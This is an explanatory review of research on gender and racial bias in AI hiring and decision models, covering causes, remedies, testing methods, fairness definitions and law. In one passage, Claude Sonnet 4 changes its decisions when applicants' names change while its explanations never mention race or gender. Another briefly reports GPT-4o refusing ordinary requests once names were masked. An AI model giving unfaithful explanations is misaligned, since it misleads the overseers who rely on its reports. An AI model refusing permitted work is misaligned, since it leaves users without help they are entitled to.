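Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, got the opposite result with embedding models, a different kind of model that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on 554 résumés, measured how close each résumé was to a job description, and selected the closest 10%. They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. Men's names did significantly better in 14 tests and women's names in three. White names did better than Black names in about 85% of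 the comparisons.

These figures show how often one group did better, not by how much, so they aren't comparable with Rozado's 56.4%. The preference for men didn't extend to Black names. When Wilson and Caliskan compared Black men with Black women, the women did better in two thirds of the tests.

Part of the racial gap may come from how common the names are. To mirror the US population, the researchers chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as Black men's names. An embedding model might rate a résumé with a rare name as less similar to the job description, whatever the person's race.

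An embedding model also measures only how similar two texts are, without choosing between people, so the result is weak evidence about how a chatbot would answer Rozado's prompts. It is more relevant to employers whose software searches résumés for the closest matches.

### Scores, job offers and dilemmas

An, Huang and colleagues, who describe their study in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), built about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills. Five models scored them from 0 to 100: two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and one each from Google, Anthropic and Meta. All five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, these were the gaps in points compared with white men:

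| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +0.379 | −0.303 |
| White | +0.223 | 0 |

Women score 0.45 points higher than men when averaged over both races. Black candidates score only 0.07 points lower than white candidates when averaged over both genders, because the high scores of Black women nearly offset the low scores of Black men.

Rozado reports each ethnic group's share without separating men and women, so the same disadvantage for Black men could exist within his almost even overall split. Anyone could check this using the first names in the answers he released.

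A gap of a third of a point out of 100 matters near a cut-off. Suppose an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, which is about 35% of applicants. The researchers estimate in VoxDev that a white woman would then be 1.4 percentage points more likely to advance than an otherwise identical white man, and a Black man 1.4 points less likely.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, also reported what they call "reverse gender hiring bias" when models scored résumés.

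Gerszberg and colleagues also found that models were more likely to hire women, but the models mostly offered them less pay. Their 2026 paper is based on a 2024 master's thesis and tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so it isn't evidence about recent ones. The models generally rated candidates with "they/them" pronouns as the most qualified, but showed no consistent preference for hiring them.

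The dilemmas used by Liu and colleagues are less like hiring, since the models chose between a man's and a woman's proposal instead of between two people. The seven models chose the woman's proposal between 51.8% and 54.6% of the time, and the preference was statistically significant in each. The researchers wrote the dilemmas in Chinese, so the preference doesn't seem to be limited to English.

The effect might have been slightly larger if Liu and colleagues hadn't asked the models to state whether gender had influenced each decision, since that question could have led the models to avoid gender bias. When the researchers dropped the question for one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the share of decisions that changed when the genders were swapped rose from 5.6% to 7.4%.

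### Does the preference depend on the occupation?

A November 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* found that language models showed almost no gender preference on average when scoring résumés, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). But women did worse than men in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. The researchers used six models to write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the person's gender assigned at random, then had models score the résumés and suggest salaries.

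Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, gives the size of the differences in *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), SMC España's collection of expert reactions. In the most segregated occupations, scores differed by about 2.7%. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Suggested salaries differed by 1.6% on average, within the range Keita and colleagues found.

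Carrasco Farré thinks these opposite gaps explain why earlier studies contradicted each other. This explanation fits some of them, such as Gaebler and colleagues' study. The applicants in that study wanted to be teachers, and two thirds of them were women, so we would expect an advantage for women based on the PNAS result. But the explanation doesn't fit An and colleagues' report in VoxDev that women's advantage persisted in male-dominated jobs, or Rozado's résumé study, in which women led in all 70 occupations.

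The PNAS study and Rozado's résumé study both found that women do better, relative to men, in jobs where more women work. Their results differ on whether women do worse than men in jobs with few women. The way the models were asked could explain part of this difference, because the PNAS models gave scores, and Rozado also found a much smaller gap when models scored one résumé at a time. But having to choose between two people should mainly magnify an existing preference, and wouldn't by itself turn a small disadvantage for women into an advantage.

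The résumés themselves are another possible reason. In the PNAS study, models wrote each résumé knowing the person's gender. After the researchers removed direct references to it, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) could still identify the gender 81% of the time. The wording could therefore have influenced the scores. In Rozado's test, swapping the labels rules this out. Bot Mutiny also notes that the results varied by model and by how the researchers signalled gender.

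Models have favoured men in other tests. When asked which of two equally qualified candidates should get an interview, some mid-sized open models recommended men more often, especially for better-paid jobs. Gaebler and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found gaps in the opposite direction from their own. Models often prefer women in hiring tests, but an employer can't assume that a particular model will do so for a particular job.

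### Blame and harm

Rozado's models clearly leaned against men in only one unfavourable scenario, the relationship dispute, and other researchers have found much the same. Levy and colleagues tested 13 models, all of which sided with women more often. The models that Si and colleagues tested blamed men more for the same conduct. Bolzoni and Capraro cite a 2024 study by Bajaj and colleagues, who gave models pairs of matching short stories, one about a man and one about a woman. The models judged the woman more favourably in 68% to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

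Bolzoni and Capraro tested ten models on questions of harm, and seven rated abuse or torture as significantly more acceptable when the victim was a man. The other three gave the same rating every time, so none of the ten rated it as more acceptable when the victim was a woman. Bolzoni and Capraro call gender bias "highly heterogeneous", but on these questions the models differed mainly in how large the gap was.

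The opposite results come from a separate task, in which the researchers showed the models sentences written in the style of a young child, for example about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. Two models attributed stereotypically boyish sentences to girls more often than girlish sentences to boys. Three did the reverse, and five showed no significant difference. Imagining that a girl owns an action figure doesn't give her an advantage, so these results don't count for or against a preference for women.

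### Are commercial hiring tools language models?

Some hiring tools may be language models, but those in the largest study of real decisions were not. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 4 million job applications that Stanford HAI's article describes. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, it trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random players, then recommended the applicants who played most like the employees. The data end in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out.

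The classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, and US guidelines treat a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 80% in about 11% of positions. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

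White applicants came out ahead in this study but slightly behind in Rozado's test. The results don't conflict, because the classifiers in this study scored people on how they played games, without using names or résumés. The researchers also couldn't change an applicant's race while keeping their play the same, so the gap could come from differences in how people played or from which employees were used as examples.

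The study is still relevant to Rozado's report because averages can hide bias. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the total looks fair. Rozado breaks down his ethnicity results by model but not by scenario, so his figures wouldn't show if a group did well in mortgage decisions and badly in asylum decisions.

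### Does the preference hold in newer models?

Rozado tested models that were current in 2025. The ten that Bolzoni and Capraro tested came out between April 2025 and June 2026, and bias did not decline steadily from older to newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, gave abusing a man to prevent a catastrophe the highest possible rating, 7.00, but gave abusing a woman a rating of 1.48. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, gave ratings of 5.06 and 4.79. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, had a gap of about five points.

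Fable 5's small gap also leaves out its refusals. It refused to answer 16 of the 50 times Bolzoni and Capraro asked about abusing a woman, but never when they asked about abusing a man.

The gaps seem small in newer tests that are closer to Rozado's favourable scenarios. *Minimal But Conditional* (posted July 2026) found minimal, conditional bias in how three current models evaluate résumés. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-Max on their dilemmas in May 2026, it chose the woman's proposal 52.6% of the time. Most of Havinga's decision models also favoured women only slightly.

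Vohra and Ravikiran had models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 rank four applicants. The largest effect of race or gender was about half the order effect of 0.11 of a rank, or roughly 0.055. Moving up one rank means overtaking one of three rivals, so an applicant gained about 0.055 / 3, or 1.8 percentage points, against each rival. As a rough comparison, the gain from a woman's label in Rozado's test was 6.4 points.

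The newer models may be less biased, but the difference could also come from the task or the documents. Only repeating the pairwise test would show how much of the 56.4% preference remains in the models companies use now, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Which of Rozado's findings have other researchers confirmed?

The table compares the main tests of language models:

| Study | Models | Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity |
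| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rozado, favourable | 20, current in 2025 | Choose one of two people | Women 56.4% | White candidates slightly behind |
| Rozado, unfavourable | Same 20 | Choose one of two people | Men 51.3% | No significant difference in any model |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Claude 2.0 | Yes or no in 70 decisions | Women ahead | White people behind |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 8, up to early 2024 | Rate teaching applicants | Women ahead | White applicants mostly behind |
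| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to jobs | Men ahead in 14 of 27 tests, women in 3 | White names ahead |
| An and colleagues, in VoxDev | 5, up to 2024 | Score résumés | Women ahead | Black men behind in most models |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | 7, up to 2024 | Hire, rate and set pay | Women hired more, mostly paid less | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 7, tested in 2026 | Choose between two proposals | Women's proposals 51.8% to 54.6% | Not tested |
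| PNAS study, in SMC España | 6 | Score résumés in 98 occupations | Near zero on average, opposite gaps by occupation | Not covered in the reactions |
| Levy and colleagues | 13 | Take sides in a couple's dispute | Women's side more often | Not tested |
| Bolzoni and Capraro | 10, from 2025 and 2026 | Rate harm to a man or woman | Harm to men more acceptable in 7 models | Not tested |

Researchers have found the preference for women in favourable decisions with both real and invented applications, in models from many developers, and in decisions outside hiring. The 56.4% figure is specific to Rozado's documents and prompts. His favourable scenarios can't show whether the preference reverses in male-dominated jobs, as the PNAS study suggests, because only the promotion and the board seat are about work, and he doesn't report results by occupation.

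There is similarly good support for the finding that models blame men more in relationship disputes.

Other studies do little to confirm the nearly even split in the other unfavourable scenarios. The hiring studies looked at who gets selected, and Tamkin and colleagues deliberately left out decisions in which a yes would hurt the person. A sentencing experiment by Lam and Mesch, cited by Bolzoni and Capraro, offers some indirect support. Several models in that experiment were more lenient towards women only when the offence was violence against a partner. This fits Rozado's results, which show a clear gap in relationship disputes but no significant one in criminal sentencing.

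The slight disadvantage for white candidates is the least certain of these findings. Tamkin and colleagues found a gap in the same direction, as did Gaebler and colleagues, but both tested models from 2024 or earlier. Wilson and Caliskan found an advantage for white candidates in embedding models. If An and colleagues are right that Black women and Black men fare very differently, a single figure for each ethnic group leaves out the main effect.

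## Where could the preference come from, and can it be removed?

Models from many developers share the preference for women, so the cause is probably something their training has in common. Rozado lists five places where it could arise:

- the text that models learn from first, much of which probably comes from elite media, universities and Wikipedia
- fine-tuning, the later training on examples of good answers, which could pass on the values of the people who write the examples and the guidelines
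- generalisation, in which a model carries an association over from one subject to another
- training on text from earlier models, which could pass on their biases or amplify them
- system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer can put in front of the user's text

He tests none of them, and in the résumé study Rozado calls the source of the bias an open question.

Hidden system prompts are the least likely of the five possible sources. Rozado used the models through the providers' APIs and wrote his own system prompts. Wang and colleagues also found the preference in open-weight models, which anyone can run without a developer's hidden instructions.

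### A stereotype about jobs and a general preference

In the résumé study, models tended to choose women more often for occupations in which more of the workers are women. The correlation was 0.48, so women's share of an occupation accounts for about 23% of the variation between occupations in how often models chose women. Models probably learned this stereotype from the text they were first trained on, in which nurses are more often women and carpenters more often men. But the stereotype alone would have led them to prefer men as carpenters, and they didn't.

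Wang and colleagues' data help to separate the stereotype from the general preference. They compared ten fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning (base models). Each model chose between 70,800 pairs of candidates in 177 occupations. Their estimates imply that a woman would win this often against an equally qualified man:

| Occupation | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
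| Smallest share of women | 49.9% | 52.7% |
| Average | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Largest share of women | 51.3% | 53.6% |

The stereotype was there before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning didn't significantly change it. Most of the general preference appeared only afterwards.

Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplified women's advantage by 396%. But the base models chose almost at random, so they couldn't show much of a preference for anything. Fine-tuning also increased the weight that models gave to education, experience, grades and skills, by 235% to 352%. Being a woman was worth 1.2 extra years of education before fine-tuning and 1.3 years afterwards. Much of the 396% could therefore come from the models learning to do the task at all.

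Fine-tuning increased the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, but the penalty for disabled candidates by only 152%. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its safety examples advocated equal standing for disabled people 34% less often than for women and 40% less often than for racial groups. This suggests that such examples help the groups they mention, but it is only a correlation in one family of models.

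### Did developers overcorrect?

Gaebler and colleagues, including Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, found that language models gave higher ratings to women and minorities. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, suggests that these ratings "may signal overcorrection", meaning that training intended to remove an old bias could have created the opposite one. This is only a hypothesis. Knowledge at Wharton, which republished the article, notes that AI generated part of it, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight.

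Overcorrection would explain the results for race better than those for gender. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 169 correspondence experiments, in which employers responded positively to women 4% more often than to men. Models could therefore have learned a small preference for women from people. The same review found that Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than white ones, so models that favour Black applicants aren't simply copying employers. But the base models already favoured Black applicants very slightly. They may have learned this from text written by earlier chatbots, which would fit Rozado's feedback loop.

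In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed Olmo 3 through three successive stages of fine-tuning. They asked it for short stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had made half the workers women, the final model would have made about 76% of them women.

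The base model couldn't follow instructions, so it got a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the first jump. The prompt then stayed the same, so it can't explain the later increases. The model also wasn't copying the proportions in its examples, since female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in the text for the first stage, and most of the 15 occupations appeared there mainly with men. Generalisation remains a plausible explanation, although making a character a woman differs from preferring a woman for a job.

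Fine-tuning can also introduce a bias when developers aren't trying to correct one. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose which of two applicants to call back, before and after fine-tuning. The main change was that fine-tuned models were 3.6% less likely to choose applicants over 45. In Olmo 3, this change came from the first stage of fine-tuning, which also improved the model's judgment of qualifications the most. A bias against older workers is probably not an overcorrection. So even if the preference for women comes from fine-tuning, developers may not have caused it by trying to help women.

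Some comparisons found similar or less bias in fine-tuned models. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), fine-tuning raised the level of expertise in models' answers but left the order of demographic groups mostly the same. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), fine-tuned models showed the least gender bias when they recommended occupations. Neither study had models choose between two people, so they don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, but they make it unlikely that fine-tuning has the same effect on every task.

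This evidence suggests that models learn job stereotypes from the text they are first trained on, and that fine-tuning brings out or adds a general preference for women. Why fine-tuning does this is still unclear.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could start by running Rozado's pairwise test on every published stage of Olmo 3. They should include pairs with a known gap in quality, to see whether gender gains weight relative to merit or whether the model just becomes less random. This would show when the preference appears but not why. To find the reason, they could train several copies of a model and change one thing in each:

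| Suspected cause | What to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First training text | Swap men and women throughout the text | The preference shifts towards men |
| Fine-tuning examples about equality | Leave them out | The preference shrinks |
| Generalisation from other subjects | Leave out only the examples about choosing people | The preference remains |
| Text from earlier models | Replace it with text written by people | The preference shrinks |
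| Hidden system prompt | Run the same model with and without it | The preference appears only with the prompt |

Another copy of the model should be trained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, because less training of any kind might weaken the preference. The system prompt is the easiest source to test. The pretraining text is the hardest, because testing it means repeating nearly all of the training, so that test would have to use a small model.

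### Does masking solve the problem?

In Rozado's favourable scenarios, about two thirds of women's lead remained after he removed the gender field. This makes sense because a name like "Emily" indicates gender almost as clearly as the word "female" does. The field mainly clarifies ambiguous names like Jordan and repeats the cue that other names already give. In the résumé study, the gap disappeared when he replaced the names with balanced "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" labels.

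The preference had to disappear once the names were removed, because swapping the gender labels then changes nothing the model sees. Any remaining difference is chance. The result can't show whether a model treats real men and women alike when an employer masks their names, because their files also differ in other ways.

Real files contain many other clues to gender, such as a women's college, a maternity leave or a "he" in a reference. The classifier in the PNAS study could usually identify gender even without direct references to it. Language models can use such clues too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a college alumni group to anonymised résumés. Models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over applicants from Georgetown and Emory. The gap shrank when the researchers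 suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason, though the colleges could also differ in prestige.

An employer could mask the college as well, but then the model would lose information about the applicant's education. In some of Rozado's scenarios, gender itself may be relevant. A doctor may need a patient's sex to interpret a blood test, and an asylum claim may be about the persecution of women.

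Masking has had mixed effects on human decisions. Åslund and Skans (2012) found that anonymous applications in the Swedish city of Gothenburg raised the chances of an interview for women and people of non-Western origin. In a French experiment, the public employment service randomly sent firms either anonymous or ordinary résumés. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) found that the firms that got anonymous ones were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One reason was that the firms had volunteered and may have been unusually open to such candidates. Another was that employers who knew a candidate's background could be more forgiving of weak points in the résumé.

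The Australian government's behavioural economics team (2017) ran a similar experiment with more than 2,000 public servants, who shortlisted invented candidates for a senior job. They were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men when they could see the candidates' gender. Hiding it removed the advantage for women.

Masking a label removes its effect, whichever group it helps. Models like those Rozado tested would then usually choose fewer women for good outcomes.

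Replacing names can also cause technical problems. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study of hiring in Japan, an automatic filter replaced every name with a placeholder for a private person, and GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. Labels such as "Candidate A" might cause fewer refusals, but many models in the résumé study favoured the letter A, so an employer would have to assign the letters at random.

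### Do instructions to be fair work?

The Japanese study also tested an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely. The researchers took 60 real American résumés, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 convert them to the standard Japanese format and paired each one with 12 men's and 12 women's names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

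Women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. With the instruction, the gap was 0.14 points, and the change wasn't statistically significant. The results don't rule out a reduction of up to about 40%. But all five models still favoured women with the instruction, including Llama, whose gap hadn't been significant without it. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap in the four models the researchers could test this way.

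The gap can also be much larger when a prompt includes an instruction meant to reduce bias. With one such prompt from Gerszberg and colleagues, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters was up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

Karvonen and Marks found that a prompt can seem to work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. They used real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

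In the simple test, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gaps across all the tests, averaged over the four instructions, were about 12 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants and women, but the gender gaps were generally smaller.

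The praise of diversity on Meta's page does not appear to explain the gaps. They were about as large when the researchers deleted that part, and they also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The instructions may also have looked effective partly because the simple test was too easy to pass. In that test, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, so few decisions were close enough for race or gender to matter. With the company details, Mistral accepted only 40%. This can't be the whole explanation, since Tamkin and colleagues measured a bias in Claude 2.0 and found that similar instructions reduced it. Either way, an employer can't rely on a test that is more lenient than its real selection process.

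The gap in the commercial models disappeared when they had to give a short explanation before answering, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of applicants. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. It noted the applicant's long experience and the résumé's poor format both times, but weighed them differently. A manager who read only one of the explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

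### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models themselves. As a model reads a text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers. Differences between groups often correspond to a particular direction in the space of these lists, much as "north" is a direction on a map. The method has four steps, which the researchers applied at every layer of the model:

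1. Average the numbers for texts about women and for texts about men. Do the same for Black and white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result, which gives a direction *u* of length 1.
3. Find where the two averages lie along *u*, and call the midpoint *b*.
4. Whenever the model reads a new text, move its numbers *v* to the midpoint along *u*.

The last step uses the formula

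*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

where *v* · *u* is the text's position along *u*. Suppose the average for women is at 3 and the average for men is at 1, so that *b* is 2. A résumé at 2.7 moves down by 0.7, and one at 1.2 moves up by 0.8. Both end up at 2, while everything at right angles to this direction stays the same. The model can then no longer use this direction to tell the two applicants apart, though some information about gender could remain elsewhere.

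The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It worked on real résumés even though the researchers had found the directions with short artificial texts. It also reduced the gap between the colleges, so it is the most effective remedy here for clues that masking would miss.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The largest drop was in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, which also became more lenient. With the company details, its acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, doesn't seem to explain the whole rise. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by accepting more of the disadvantaged group would raise the overall rate by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed something else about the model's judgment too.

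Most employers couldn't use this method because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the developers of GPT-4o and Claude don't give their customers. The developers could apply it themselves, but Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open models.

### Would a human reviewer catch the bias?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people in the United States. Each task had five résumés: two from white men, two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one from an unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to read them and then chose three people to interview. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias.

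The analysis left out tasks in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. The other participants had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded how often white men were the majority. The last column converts this into the share of interviews that went to white men. These are the results for high-status jobs:

| AI recommendations favouring white men | White majority among those chosen | Interviews for white men |
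| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI advice | 49% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% | 63% |
| 74% | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 25% | 42% |
| 0% | 9% | 36% |

People followed biased advice up to 90% of the time. The effect on interviews was smaller but still large. People resisted only the most extreme advice, and only slightly. When the bias was moderate, their choices matched the advice almost exactly. Rozado's gender gap is smaller than that moderate bias, so a reviewer would probably reproduce most of it.

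Distrusting the AI didn't fully protect participants from its influence. When it recommended only non-white men for high-status jobs, even participants who considered its recommendations poor chose a white majority about 45 percentage points less often.

The experiment covered race but not gender. The participants were online volunteers, not professional recruiters, and they had little time and nothing at stake. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might read more carefully. Employers could ask reviewers to choose before they see the AI's recommendation, though Wilson and colleagues didn't test this.

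### What can tracking outcomes reveal?

Rozado recommends that organisations track how often the model chooses each group, even if they mask names. This can reveal problems that remain after masking, such as a model reacting to gendered wording. An employer has to record gender separately for this tracking and keep it out of the prompt.

If a model picks women 56.4% of the time, an employer would need about 480 choices between a man and a woman to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. A company with 20 promotions a year would take more than two decades to make that many.

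The result can also be hard to interpret because real applicants differ in more than gender. A gap may come from differences in qualifications, and an even split may hide a bias that offsets those differences. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports a similar problem in Gaebler and colleagues' study, where a common measure that compares two groups' selection rates showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Tracking is useful for flagging a possible problem, but a controlled test is better for finding the cause.

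### A label-swap test for employers

An employer could test its own system in an afternoon:

1. Take about 240 pairs of old files for one kind of decision, such as promotions. Both people in a pair should have been realistic candidates. Remove names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender.
2. Put a man's name on one file and a woman's on the other, and place the files in random order. Use the same model, settings, instructions and company description as in real decisions.
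3. Swap the names, leave everything else as it is, and ask again in a new conversation.
4. Count the pairs in which the woman won both times (*W*) and those in which the man won both times (*M*). Ignore the rest.
5. Calculate (*W* − *M*)² / (*W* + *M*). A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

This is McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks also used. If the woman won both times in 62 pairs and the man in 31, the result would be (62 − 31)² / (62 + 31), or about 10.3, which is clear evidence of a preference for women. With 240 pairs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Rozado's, even if the model's choices are otherwise close to random. A smaller gap could go unnoticed, so a result below 3.84 doesn't prove that the model is neutral.

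If the model assesses one person at a time, the employer can run each file once with a man's name and once with a woman's. *W* is the number of files the model accepts only under the woman's name, and *M* is the number it accepts only under the man's. The employer should repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, because a page of company information was enough to create a gap in Karvonen and Marks' experiments.

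## Which kind of fairness is at stake, and what does the law require?

An employer that finds such a preference in its own system has to decide whether the preference is fair and whether it is legal. Under both main ideas of fairness, a test like Rozado's should produce an even split. Someone who wants to correct for past discrimination might defend the preference for women, but US law allows such corrections only in narrow circumstances.

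### The case for each view

Defenders of individual fairness argue that decisions are about people, not groups. A man who loses a promotion because of the label has usually done nothing to hold women back, and the woman who gets it may never have been held back herself. Chief Justice John Roberts made this argument about race in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina: "Eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it." Individual fairness is also relatively easy to check, because anyone with access to the system can change the label and see whether the decision changes.

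Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012). Let *P*(*x*) be person *x*'s chance of selection, and let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how much two people differ in ways that matter for the decision. Then, in its simplest form, the rule is

|*P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

In Rozado's test, the same document appears under two names, so *d* is 0 and any preference for either name breaks the rule.

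The hard part is choosing *d*, because someone has to decide, without help from the formula, whether a career break or a degree from a famous college matters.

Defenders of group fairness reply that the records may be unfair. In Jung's experiment, Egyptian loan officers approved the same application more often under a man's name. Men would then build longer credit histories, and a later lender who treated equal histories equally would pass the advantage on. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson made a similar point in her dissent in the admissions cases, writing that "deeming race irrelevant in law does not make it so in life." Unequal treatment is also hard to see from outside, because a rejected applicant doesn't know how the company treated anyone else. The share of women it promotes is easy to measure.

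Equal selection rates alone are a weak test of fairness, though. A company could pass it by promoting the best men and randomly chosen women at the same rate. Anthis, Lum and colleagues note in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that hardly anyone considers equal selection rates sufficient for fairness.

### Why definitions of group fairness conflict

There are several other definitions, and most of them concern mistakes. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay:

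- The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the bank approves.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who would default that the bank approves anyway.
- Precision is the share of approved people who do repay.

A bank could aim to make any of these equal across groups. But if the groups differ in how many people would repay (the base rate), it can't make all three equal unless its predictions are perfect. Here is an example with 100 applicants in each group:

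| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay (base rate) | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 4 |
| True positive rate | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| Precision | 40 / 50 = 80% | 16 / 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

With a base rate of *p*, the general formula is

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

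For group A, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The bank approves 50 people from group A but only 20 from group B, so it doesn't meet the standard of equal selection rates either.

Rozado slightly overstates the result when he writes that, with different base rates, it is impossible to equalise false positive rates and precision unless predictions are perfect. Both can be equal if the true positive rates differ, so the conflict is between all three measures. For example, if the bank approved only 20% of the people in group A who would repay, both groups would have a precision of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. But a reliable borrower in group A would have a 20% chance of a loan, compared with 80% in group B.

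### What would separate the two views?

This conflict matters for real banks but doesn't arise in Rozado's experiment. The label swap gives both groups the same documents, so their base rates are equal and, under the formula, their error rates can be equal too. For the same reason, a 50% share is fair under both views of fairness, so the experiment can't show which one a model follows.

To separate the two kinds of fairness, a researcher would have to give men and women records of different strength. Suppose the man has the stronger record in 70 of 100 pairs. A model that always picked the stronger record would choose women 30% of the time, while one that produced equal outcomes would choose them 50% of the time. A model that picked at random would also reach 50%, so the researcher would need to use pairs of two men or two women to check that the model can tell a strong record from a weak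 one.

A model that is given one pair at a time also has no record of how many women it has already chosen. It could raise women's share only by giving each woman a small advantage, regardless of her file. The 56.4% could result from such an advantage, and a defender of corrective justice might approve of it as compensation for obstacles that women's records don't show.

But the pattern of the preference doesn't fit that reading well. A policy meant to correct an imbalance would favour women most in jobs where few women work. In the résumé study, the models tended to favour women more in occupations that already employ more of them. In the 2026 test, they favoured women for child custody, though most American parents with custody are already mothers. Even someone who supports corrective preferences would have trouble defending these.

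Rozado recommends that designers say openly which kind of fairness they are aiming for. That may be feasible for a tool for deciding promotions, but less so for a model like the one behind ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair in all its uses, because different populations and decisions call for different standards. They suggest evaluating models separately in each context.

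### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law has two main categories. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking requirement, such as a minimum height, that excludes one group more often and isn't necessary for the job. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both in employment.

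A preference triggered by the gender label is closer to disparate treatment. The label swap almost literally applies a test the Supreme Court explained in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) for whether sex caused a decision, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

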